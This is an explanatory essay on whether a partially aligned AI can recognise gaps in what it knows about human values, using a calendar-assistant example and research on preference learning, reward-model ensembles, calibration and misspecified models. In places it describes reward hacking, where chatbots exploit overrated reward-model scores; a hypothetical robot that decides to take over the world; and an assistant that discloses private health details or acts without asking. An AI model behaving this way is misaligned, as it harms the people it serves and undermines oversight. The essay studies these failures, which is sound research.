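# Whether a partially aligned AI can recognise the limits of its understanding of human values and restrict its actions accordingly

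## The proposal and what it requires

A partially aligned AI has learned some of what people value and is wrong or ignorant about the rest. Since at least 2016, AI safety researchers have asked whether such a system could still be safe if it recognised the limits of its understanding and restricted its actions accordingly.

Suppose an assistant program runs a manager's calendar. From two years of her corrections, it has learned that she dislikes meetings before ten, wants travel time between appointments, and is more willing to reschedule meetings with her staff than with clients. It has learned nothing about her wishes on privacy because the subject never came up. A client asks to meet on Thursday afternoon, when she has an appointment at an oncology clinic. The assistant can offer Friday. It can also explain why, and clients tend to accept a postponement more readily when they are given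 a reason.

To act within its understanding, the assistant would offer Friday, which it has good grounds to think she would approve, and either leave the clinic out of the message or ask her first. It could still reschedule meetings. This looks easy to a human reader because they already know that people may want to keep an illness private. For the assistant, the only difference between the two messages is that one is friendlier. It would have to work out that naming the clinic raises a question that two years of evidence about scheduling do not settle.

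The manager could tell it, but she probably won't. One reason, according to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), is that most human values are implicit, meaning that people rely on them without being aware of it.

A reward function (or utility function) is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Here it is usually a guess at what people want. A system can hold several such guesses at once, and each is called a reward hypothesis. Suppose the assistant has two. In the first, the manager does not mind clients hearing about her health, and the friendlier message scores 1 point. In the second, she minds a good deal, and the same message scores −5. The assistant starts by giving the second hypothesis a probability of 10%, which is called the prior because it comes before any evidence. The manager then deletes a line about a dentist from a draft. The assistant thinks she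 is four times as likely to do this if she minds as if she doesn't, so it raises the probability to about 31%, which is called the posterior.

The factor of four comes from the assistant's model of the human, meaning its assumptions about how people's words and choices reflect what they want. If she cut the line only to save space, the assumption was false and the update was a mistake. Besides this form of misspecification, there is a second, in which the assistant's list of hypotheses omits the truth. An assistant whose hypotheses all concern the time and length of meetings could observe her for ten years and never conclude that she cares who knows about the clinic.

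Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Because it is an average, it can hide overconfidence about one kind of decision. Suppose the assistant claims 95% confidence every time, and gets 950 of 1,000 scheduling decisions right but only 5 of 10 privacy decisions. It is right 94.6% of the time overall, so it looks well calibrated despite being overconfident about privacy. The problem gets worse under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it now meets, for instance if the manager joins a firm where clients can read her calendar.

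### An early statement

In *Risks from Approximate Value Learning*, a short post on the web forum LessWrong, David Scott Krueger (2016) asked how good or bad it would be to have a method that learns human values well but imperfectly. Some failures would be dramatic, and Krueger cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of an AI that tiles the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Others would be fairly harmless. An AI that did not understand the pleasure of taste might feed people nourishing but very dull meals. Krueger then suggested a more significant harmless case, in which an AI has gaps in its knowledge of human values but is "corrigible" and deals in a "desirable" way with its doubts about what it should maximise.

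The post gives the idea only that one sentence, and it leaves "desirable" almost entirely undefined. "Corrigible" had a somewhat firmer meaning. It describes a system disposed to accept correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Yudkowsky, Benja Fallenstein, Nate Soares and Stuart Armstrong introduced the notion in a report whose abstract appears in *New paper* (2014), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They wanted a system that has a working off switch and no incentive either to prevent people from pressing it or to cause them to press it. This disposition should also carry over to any new subsystem it builds and to modified versions of itself. None of the proposals they examined met all of these demands.

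As a contrast, Krueger describes a robot whose value learning is good enough to fold towels and do other chores that are hard to specify. Every second there is a 1 in 100,000,000 chance that it decides to take over the world. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the robot has roughly a 73% chance of passing a year of safety tests. On average it fails after 100 million seconds, a little over three years.

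The number is invented, but it shows how little a clean record can prove. A tester who initially thought there was a 50% chance that the robot had the flaw should still put the chance at 42% after the perfect year. If the manufacturer sold a thousand robots with the flaw, the first catastrophic decision would come, on average, after about 28 hours. This assumes that the rate is the same in people's homes as in the laboratory, which is optimistic.

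Partial success at value learning also raises a commercial worry, because it makes a riskier product viable. Krueger noted that without good-enough value learning, companies might leave such tasks alone, or build the robot from separately trained parts and hand-written rules, which would perform worse but be safer.

### Why a closer match does not settle it

Two theoretical results give reason not to rely on better training to shrink the gaps in a system's understanding until they stop mattering.

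*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a reward function that covers only some of what people care about. In its example, the designers of a recommendation system value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and limited attention caps the sum of their squares at 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the reward function. At first the system finds real improvements and total value rises. After that it can raise the rewarded qualities only by taking resources from the other two. An even split would give each quality 5, for a total of 20. Maximising revenue and engagement gives about 7.1 each, for a total of about 14.1 if diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. If they can fall further, so can the total, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell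 proved that under fairly general conditions the loss has no limit.

The designers in this example care about diversity, but their reward function cannot mark it as "unknown". It gives diversity a weight of zero, the same weight as something nobody cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either that people revise the reward function at intervals or that the system limit its effect on everything the function leaves out.

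*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines systems that pass a strict test of agreement with human values. In one example, an AI controls a railway with two trains and two switches, so there are four possible outcomes. People rate both trains going straight at 0.9, a detour for one train at 0.7 or 0.4, and a crash at 0. The controller agrees with people on the three harmless outcomes but rates the crash at 1.0. It passes a test that tolerates disagreement on a quarter of outcomes, yet it will crash the trains if it has enough power to bring about the outcome it rates highest. Under one model of a continuous world, Cross and colleagues proved that a value function this bad can pass the test however strict the test is.

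They also stress that they proved only that such a function exists. It resembles human values except for a thin spike at the worst possible outcome, and they do not expect training to produce functions like it naturally. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust a test score on its own, but weak evidence about what real systems contain. It still matters for the proposal, because the controller is not unsure about the crash, so asking it to stop where it is uncertain would change nothing.

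In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) call full alignment impossible in theory and in practice, because it is hard to decide who chooses the values and which ones, values change over time, and encoding them is technically difficult. These difficulties suggest that training is very unlikely to remove the gaps altogether. They don't show that it is impossible, but the weaker claim is enough to make the proposal interesting. Van Lier and colleagues also point out that a very closely aligned system may still learn behaviour that people find unacceptable, and they want designers to ask which remaining failures society can accept.

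The proposal therefore has a modest aim. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes the minimalist goal of tying AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoiding unsafe outcomes from the maximalist goal of finding the best scheme. Restricting a system to what it understands fits the minimalist goal. It is also an example of what Taylor et al. (2016), borrowing a term from Soares and Fallenstein, call error tolerance, which means designing systems that avoid large side effects even when their objective is somewhat wrong. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) similarly distinguishes full alignment, which holds on any input, from practical alignment, which concerns a system's behaviour on the inputs it actually receives. A system that acted only within the limits of its understanding might be practically aligned without being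 fully aligned.

### Trying and knowing

The calendar assistant may already be aligned in a narrower sense of the word. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Paul Christiano (2018) proposed that an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. He compares it to a human assistant who buys apples for his employer because he thinks she likes them, when she actually prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned by this definition because he was trying to get her what she wanted. Knowing more about her tastes would make him better at his job, but it wouldn't make him more aligned.

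By this standard, a system can send the client a note about the oncology clinic and still be aligned. Christiano's alignment is about a system's motive, whereas Krueger's partial alignment is mostly about its knowledge. Christiano separates the two because he regards many of the problems of knowledge as less urgent than the problem of motive, and expects them to need quite different techniques. A system that is trying to help also has some reason to find out what it is missing, which a system with other aims lacks.

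But the motive does not do the finding out. Christiano says that an aligned assistant would decide whether to ask about apples and oranges by weighing how important the choice is to her, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. Each of these is a further judgement about the person, and the assistant can get any of them wrong. Christiano grants this: it may misjudge when it is acceptable to interrupt, and so fail to ask a question it should have asked. A safe partially aligned system needs good judgement about its own ignorance, and his definition files that under competence. (He also calls the definition extremely imprecise, since nobody has made clear what "trying" means for a machine.)

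### Four requirements

The proposal only works if a system can represent what it doesn't know about human values, notice when its model of people fails, choose actions that respect those limits, and keep doing so as it becomes more capable. It needs all four abilities because each depends on the others.

To represent its ignorance, an AI needs something other than a single fixed reward function. Researchers often use assistance games for this, in which a person and a robot share one utility function that only the person knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states the premises that the robot starts out uncertain about the person's preferences and treats human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. *Positive Alignment* (2026) adds that people often misjudge what will make them better off, so some of the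 uncertainty would remain even after a perfectly frank conversation with the user. An assistant that has a cautious decision rule but doesn't represent its ignorance gives privacy a weight of zero and sends the friendlier message, because it has no uncertainty to apply the rule to.

A system can also represent a great deal of uncertainty and still miss the part that matters. The assistant might spread its probabilities over forty hypotheses about meeting times, none of which covers who learns what. van Lier and colleagues' distinction between uncertainties and unknowns applies here, because a system can assign a probability only to a possibility that someone has listed. To catch an omission, the assistant needs some sign that its whole list is inadequate, such as a run of corrections that none of its hypotheses predicted. Without such a sign, the assistant has no recorded uncertainty about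 the clinic, so it sends the message however careful its decision rule is.

An assistant can recognise its uncertainty about human values without restricting its actions accordingly. In the example with two hypotheses, there is a 10% chance that the manager minds. An assistant that maximises the average reward computes 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 and names the clinic because the result is positive. It has represented its uncertainty faithfully but still risked her privacy. To respect the limit, it would have to act conservatively, staying close to what it knows to be acceptable even if that reduces the expected benefit, or defer, leaving the decision to her. Stuart Armstrong, Steven Byrnes and Rohin Shah disagree about whether anyone can define "conservative" without already knowing the missing values.

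Neither timidity nor corrigibility, however strong, can replace the proposal's other requirements. An assistant that only repeated messages the manager had already approved would hardly need a view on privacy, but it would be of little use. Even then, after her move to the new firm, a familiar calendar entry might tell a client too much. Corrigibility helps with mistakes that someone notices in time. If the assistant has already sent a client private information, the manager can switch it off but cannot undo the disclosure.

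The system's restrictions must also last as it becomes more confident and capable. A system may defer at first because it is uncertain, then lose that reason as its confidence grows. Researchers study this possibility in the off-switch game, where a robot can act, defer to a person or do nothing. Greater capability also opens up actions that nobody considered when setting the limits, and in the model of Cross and colleagues, more optimising power leads a flawed system to the outcome it wrongly rates highest. An assistant that misunderstands its user's values can embarrass the user if it only drafts emails, but could do far more damage if it has authority to negotiate contracts and direct other programs.

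The values may change in the meantime. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" for when AI systems change the preferences by which people judge them. After some years of letting the assistant handle her correspondence, the manager may have grown used to clients knowing about her health, and may answer its questions differently than she would have at the start. Even if the assistant asked faithfully, its own conduct would have helped to shape her answers.

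## How a system can represent what it does not know about human preferences

When the manager deleted the line about a dentist, the calendar assistant simply assumed that she was four times as likely to delete it if she minds clients hearing about her health as if she does not. A system that learns preferences needs a way to calculate that factor.

### Learning from a person's choices

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions to derive a probability distribution over reward functions. The method starts with a set of possible reward functions and a prior probability for each. It also needs a likelihood, the probability that the person would make a given choice if a given reward function were the true one. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior. The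 same rule works for other kinds of evidence. Inverse reward design, for example, applies it to a reward function that a designer wrote.

Researchers usually take the likelihood from the Boltzmann model, which borrows its formula from physics. The probability that a person with reward function r picks option c is

P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) ÷ Σ exp(β × r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ open to her. The number β is the rationality parameter. At zero she picks at random, and as β grows she comes ever closer to always picking the best option. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a justification for this formula. Suppose all we know is that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average. Many patterns of choice fit that description, and the Boltzmann pattern is the one with the highest entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumption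 about how she chooses.

The two hypotheses and their rewards are the same as before. Leaving the detail in scores 1 if she doesn't mind it and −5 if she does, and cutting it scores 0 either way. With β set to 1, the chance that she cuts the detail is 1 ÷ (1 + e) = 0.27 if she doesn't mind it and 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻⁵) = 0.99 if she does. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.9 × 0.27 = 0.242 and 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. The posterior probability that she minds is therefore 0.099 ÷ 0.341, or 29%, close to the 31% found by assuming a factor of four. A second deletion would raise it to 60% and a third to 85%, if each deletion is separate evidence.

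The result depends heavily on β. The last column below is the average reward the assistant expects from naming the clinic.

| β | Chance she cuts the line if she doesn't mind | Chance she cuts it if she minds | Posterior that she minds | Average reward of naming the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 13% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 29% | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 70% | −3.2 |

The manager does the same thing in every row. The assistant still names the clinic when β is 0.1, but not when β is 1 or 3.

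If the assistant doesn't know the size of the rewards either, it cannot work out β, which measures how carefully a person chooses, from that person's choices. The formula for predicting the choices contains only the product of β and the reward, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. A person who cares a little and chooses carefully is predicted to make the same choices as one who cares a lot and chooses carelessly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β therefore requires a calibration reward function, meaning a task where researchers already know what each option is worth to the person.

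In simulations, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β harmed learning more than underestimating it. This is because, when a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the manager doesn't mind and cut the line by mistake, the likelihood of the true hypothesis is 27% with β at 1 and 5% with β at 3.

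A low β is usually the careful setting for learning, but it can lead to less cautious action. In the table, only the low value leads the assistant to disclose the appointment. The assistant learns so little from the deletion that its decision still depends mainly on the prior, which makes it unlikely that she minds.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β between judgements instead of using one value for all of them, so that judgements likely to be biased count for less. This should help when someone knows where the bias is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further, arguing that accurate inference needs richer models of how people with limited time and attention choose.

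### Reward models and ensembles

Nobody can list every hypothesis about what people want from a chatbot, so developers train a reward model, a neural network that reads a request and a reply and outputs a score. Human raters compare pairs of replies and pick the one they prefer. With two options and β fixed at 1, the Boltzmann formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers reply a to reply b depends only on the difference between their scores. If a scores 1 point higher than b, that chance is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this model.

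A chatbot's reward model is a single reward function, the one that best fits the data on human preferences. It omits the information a posterior distribution would include about how probable the alternatives are. Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot tends to find replies that the reward model overrates, which researchers call reward hacking or overoptimisation.

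An ensemble recovers some of the lost uncertainty. Developers train several reward models from different random starting points and treat disagreement among them as a sign of ignorance. Suppose five models score the message about the clinic at 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1. Their average is 1, the same as if they had all scored it close to 1, but the spread in their scores indicates that the average may be unreliable.

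Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores from several reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. When the system picked the best of many candidate replies, they saw no overoptimisation with either of the last two, more cautious rules, but the plain average did overoptimise when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules eliminated overoptimisation only when combined with a small penalty for departing from the original chatbot's behaviour.

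Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less hopeful conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models from five separate pretraining runs (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from general text). The reward models were about equally accurate on familiar data but disagreed about replies selected for high scores. When two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 replies, they chose different ones more than half the time.

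This disagreement improved results in one summarising task. With an ensemble from different pretraining runs, the system beat its untuned version 90% of the time, against 87.3% with an ensemble that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% with a single model. But some flaws appeared in every member. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50% of replies were. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and in another, where the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and omitted numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad replies but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

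Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved in general that no statistic calculated from an ensemble's scores alone can detect an error shared by every judge. Suppose every judge gives a reply 8 out of 10. The scores are identical whether the reply deserves an 8, or deserves a 3 and every judge overrates it by 5. Finding a shared error therefore requires outside evidence or further assumptions.

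They also calculate that J judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to J ÷ (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. In their tests, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than two. The tests were small, and they measured errors against another learned judge. That judge's random errors look like mistakes shared by all the others, so the true figure may be somewhat higher than 1.5. Finding a good outside reference was also difficult. Two candidate judges agreed moderately on mathematics problems (a correlation of 0.42) but tended to rank replies to open-ended prompts in opposite orders (−0.21), and most questions about values are open-ended.

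Training runs show the same failure. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models judged a system's answers to school mathematics problems. The system's accuracy improved at first, then fell while the reward from the judging models kept rising. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, lists robustness to a misspecified reward among the field's most important open problems.

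*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes using disagreement as a safeguard. The method discounts a reward when an ensemble's value estimates differ or when annotators' ratings vary. It cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but both the tasks and the annotators were simulated. More importantly, Singha assumes that the average error in the reward never exceeds some increasing function of the two measured uncertainties. An error shared by every model and every annotator breaks this assumption, and a partially aligned system most needs to detect errors of this kind.

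### When the raters want different things

Everything so far treats feedback as coming from one source with one set of preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what happens when feedback depends on information the reward model never sees, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater followed. They call this information hidden context.

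Their example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would mostly rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 points. On average, showing it is worth 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points. But a comparison records only which reply a user preferred, not how strongly. The grant information loses four comparisons out of five, so the reward model scores it 1.4 points lower than the alternative.

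Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, standard preference learning ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to an option's average chance of winning a comparison. They also proved that when there is hidden context, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. More feedback of the same kind would not help the low-income students.

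Distributional preference learning gives each reply a range of possible scores, with a probability for each, instead of a single score. It was tested on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which raters had judged half the pairs of replies for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The model was not told which criterion applied to each pair. In one version of the method, the visible text could explain a 0.89 share of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture reflects the conflict between the two criteria.

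They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25.1% of cases. A distributional model, which represents the conflict, did worse when it scored replies by their average, at 32.1%. It did better only when it scored each reply more cautiously, by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which lowered the rate to 13.4%. With that scoring, its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the standard model.

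Even the distribution loses some information. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that it averages over the raters separately for each option, so it might show that a fifth of people object to one reply and a fifth to another, but not whether they are the same people. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) uses the general idea of a distribution to derive a single formula for the reward to optimise, replacing the separate rules that earlier work used for ensembles.

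### What a 50% can mean

Suppose the assistant puts the chance that disclosure is unwelcome at 50%. That number could describe at least three different situations.

| What lies behind the 50% | The calendar case | What asking would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The manager has a firm view that the assistant hasn't learned | One honest answer could settle it |
| Disagreement | The assistant serves many managers, and half of them mind | Each answer settles it for one manager |
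| No settled preference | She wants clients to understand her absences, wants to keep her illness private, and hasn't decided which matters more | She may answer differently each time, or make up her mind because of the question |

Ensembles are meant to detect ignorance. If raters are evenly split and data is plentiful, all five models in an ensemble may learn to predict 50% and so agree perfectly. Distributional preference learning is meant to capture disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that it does not try to model the uncertainty that comes from limited data, and its distributions can stay wide even with infinite data. They also count a person's inconsistency as hidden context, so a wide distribution could come from people with firm, opposing views or from people who waver.

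A system that mistakes disagreement among people for its own ignorance will look for the one right answer and may impose the majority's. If it mistakes a preference someone hasn't settled for one it hasn't learned yet, it may keep asking until it gets an answer, then treat that answer as what the person had wanted all along.

### Eckersley's argument for uncertain objectives

Some conflicts between values may have no resolution for a system to learn. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, bases this argument on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different people exist. He distinguishes a person who doesn't know which of two options is better, a person who is indifferent, and a person who is torn between aims that cannot be traded off. He says existing systems can represent the first two but treat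 the third as either unsure or indifferent.

One of the theorems he uses, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, involves four conditions that each seem hard to reject. Suppose a thousand people all have a welfare of 100. Raising them to 101 and adding many people at a welfare of 1, whose lives are just worth living, does not make things worse (the dominance addition condition). If the added group is large enough, a population of the same total size with everyone at 2 is at least as good as this unequal one (inequality aversion), and the same number of people all at 3 is better still (egalitarian dominance). The larger population at 3 must therefore be better than the original thousand. But under the quality condition, some population of very happy people, which we can take to be the original thousand, is at least as good as any population with such low welfare. These conclusions contradict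 each other, so no complete ranking of outcomes can satisfy all four conditions.

Eckersley proposes treating this contradiction as a sign that the system's objective should be uncertain, and calculates how much uncertainty is needed. In one version, the system may treat two outcomes as incomparable. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in the cycle must then be incomparable, because if only one were, the others would together imply a ranking of its two outcomes. In another version, the system assigns a probability that one outcome is better than the other. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. For a cycle of n conditions, at least one must be 1/n or more.

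The second theorem is valid, but a completely confident system can satisfy it. Such a system could assign a 100% probability to violating the quality condition and 0% to violating each of the other three. The theorem rules out certainty that all four conditions hold, but it does not require doubt about any of them. Some philosophers do reject one of the conditions. Eckersley cites a defence of the "repugnant conclusion", which says that for any very happy population there is a better one made up of vastly more people whose lives are barely worth living.

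He replies that building such a choice into a system would be irresponsible while moral uncertainty is high and there is no political consensus. This is a good reason for designers to hold back, but the uncertainty is a premise of his argument, not a consequence of the impossibility theorem. A system can also call two outcomes incomparable without being in doubt, since it could be quite sure that neither is better.

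The argument is more convincing as a criticism of reward functions. Even if raters answered every comparison in the cycle firmly and sincerely, no reward model that gives each outcome one number could reproduce all their answers. Averaging over many reward hypotheses doesn't solve this, because each hypothesis is a complete ranking, so the posterior gives no probability to the possibility that there is no correct ranking. It is unclear how often this matters outside population ethics. Eckersley conjectures that freedom, knowledge and fairness produce similar contradictions, and mentions early results about fairness.

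He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not disempower others unless those others threaten a wide range of objectives. He offers no proof, and an agent that is unsure which of two goals is right may still seek more resources, since they would help with either. Even a harmless agent would need some way to act when its possible goals favour different actions. It could do nothing, ask a person, pick at random or look for a clearly better option, but he admits that none of these is ideal.

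### Measuring calibration

The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group predictions by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were correct. They then average the gaps, weighting each group by its number of predictions. A perfect score is zero.

*RewardUQ* (2026), from researchers at ETH Zurich, used this measure to compare ensembles with Bayesian and other methods for attaching uncertainty to a reward model. In the models they examined for calibration, the error stayed below 0.1, or 10 percentage points. No method was best throughout, and the underlying model's size and earlier training made the most difference. The researchers also scored the upper and lower bounds on each method's predictions. A bound is penalised only if the true frequency lies beyond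 it, so a model that always answered "between 0% and 100%" would get a perfect score. To guard against this, they also measured how often a model was both confident and right.

The table shows an invented test in which the calendar assistant predicts which of two drafts the manager will prefer. The two predictions in the last row are about disclosing an illness, and the rest are about scheduling.

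| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right | Share right | Gap (points) | Contribution to the error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 300 | 246 | 82% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 95% | 498 | 468 | 94% | 1 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 2 | 0 | 0% | 99 | 0.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 830 | 83% | | 1.7 |

An error of 1.7 points is very good, since *RewardUQ* accepted anything up to 5 when choosing settings for its models. Yet the assistant was almost certain about the two disclosures and wrong both times. These mistakes add only 0.2 points to the error because they make up 0.2% of the predictions, and a rare kind of case can never add more than its share of the predictions. In practice they would be even harder to see, because hundreds of easy predictions at 99% would probably fall into the same group.

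The measure also does not account for how much harm each mistake does. If a wrong guess about scheduling does the manager 1 unit of harm and a disclosed illness does her 500, the two disclosures account for 1,000 of the 1,168 units. It would be better to test the sensitive cases separately and weight them by harm, but someone would have to know in advance which cases are sensitive.

A deeper problem is that the test compares predictions with people's choices, from which only the product of β and the reward can be inferred. An assistant could therefore be perfectly calibrated about which draft the manager will pick and still be wrong about how much she cares. If she has no settled preference, the test treats whatever she happened to choose that day as the right answer.

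Rare cases also take a long time to collect. To be 95% confident that the assistant is right about disclosures at least 99% of the time, a tester would need to see it handle about 300 disclosures in a row without a mistake. Disclosures make up two in every thousand predictions, so the test would need about 150,000 predictions. If the assistant made 40 a day, that would take more than ten years.

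## How a wrong model of people produces confident mistakes

Ten more years of evidence might not help the calendar assistant. If none of its hypotheses is true, more evidence can make it increasingly certain of a false one, even if it calculates everything correctly.

Suppose the manager often sends large files to clients and picks one of two services each time. Service A is usually faster and service B is usually cheaper. The assistant has two hypotheses about what she wants. If she wants speed, she will pick A 80% of the time, and if she wants low cost, 40% of the time. In fact she cares about privacy, which neither hypothesis includes. Service A keeps no copies, so she uses it for anything sensitive, which is 70% of what she sends.

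Each time she picks A, the odds in favour of speed double, because 0.8 is twice 0.4. Each time she picks B, they fall to a third, because 0.2 is a third of 0.6. The assistant starts with even odds and watches her pick A 35 times out of 50. The odds are now 2³⁵ ÷ 3¹⁵, or about 2,400 to 1, so it is 99.96% sure that she wants speed. After 100 choices in the same proportion, the odds would be 5.7 million to 1.

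These odds only compare the two hypotheses with each other. If the assistant had also considered privacy, whose prediction of 70% is correct, and had given all three hypotheses equal priors, it would now put privacy at 80% and speed at 20%. The 50 choices favour privacy over speed by only about 4 to 1. The figure of 2,400 measures how much better speed predicts her choices than low cost does, and is very little evidence that speed is right. Privacy would eventually overtake speed even from a small prior. If it started at a thousandth of the probability of speed, it would draw level after about 245 choices, but if it started at zero, it would never catch up.

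The mistake is nearly harmless while A and B are the only options. Then a third service appears that is faster than both but shares files with advertisers. The assistant switches everything to the new service. It is almost certain what she wants, so it has almost no reason to ask her first.

### Where the posterior goes when the truth is missing

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up concentrated on a set of values he called the asymptotic carrier. This set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but may contain several values when it is incorrect. Which values it then contains depends on the model, the prior and the real source of the data.

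The usual way to predict which hypothesis the posterior will favour is to compare their Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much worse each hypothesis predicts an observation, on average, than the truth would. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior concentrates near the available hypotheses with the smallest divergence, even if that divergence is large. Here the divergence is 0.028 per choice for speed and 0.184 for low cost, so the posterior concentrates on speed.

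Berk also gave an example in which the posterior never settles. Something similar would happen to the assistant if the manager picked A about 61.3% of the time. At that rate the two hypotheses predict her choices equally well on average, but the assistant wouldn't stay close to 50%, because every chance run of choices moves the odds and later choices don't tend to reverse the shift. After 100 choices there is about a 60% chance that it is at least 99% sure of one hypothesis. Given long enough, it would swing repeatedly between near-certainty about speed and near-certainty about cost.

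### What behaviour leaves open

Adding privacy to the list would fix the file example. A different problem would remain even if the list contained every possible reward function and the assistant could watch the manager forever. Her actions depend both on what she wants and on how well she pursues it, and the assistant sees only the actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the link between a person's wants and actions a planner. The planner, which includes all her skill and biases, turns a reward function into a policy, meaning a rule for what she does in every situation. They assume that the system already has the exact policy, so further observation would add nothing. Its task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. They point out that for any reward function, some planner would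 produce exactly the observed behaviour. Behaviour therefore cannot rule out any values without assumptions about the planner.

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually apply Occam's razor and favour the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations of the manager's behaviour are extremely simple.

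| What she supposedly wants | How she supposedly chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | She acts as she does whatever she wants |
| In every situation, to do exactly what she does | She always picks what she wants most |
| In every situation, to do anything except what she does | She always picks what she wants least |

A program for any of these three explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a few more lines. Any explanation that fits must generate her behaviour when its planner is run on its reward function, so it cannot be much shorter than that description. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible.

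Reversing both halves of the true explanation produces a more worrying rival. The manager who wants to keep her illness private, and mostly succeeds, becomes a manager who wants everyone to know and mostly fails. This adds only two minus signs to the program. The Boltzmann formula has the same weakness, since setting β to −1 and reversing every reward leaves its predictions unchanged. Researchers avoid this by assuming that β is positive, meaning that people tend to choose what they want. That assumption is surely sensible, but it doesn't come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative.

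They illustrate the reversal with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds both of the remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet her call is rational in both cases.

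In practice we could watch her play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but reply that interpreting her behaviour there already requires many normative assumptions. The steps of her reasoning might also reveal what she wants, if we could tell what the symbols in her head stand for.

The paper uses an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy a system follows, at least one reward function that fits the behaviour gives it high regret, meaning a large gap between what it achieves and the best it could have achieved. This regret is at least half the largest that any policy could have.

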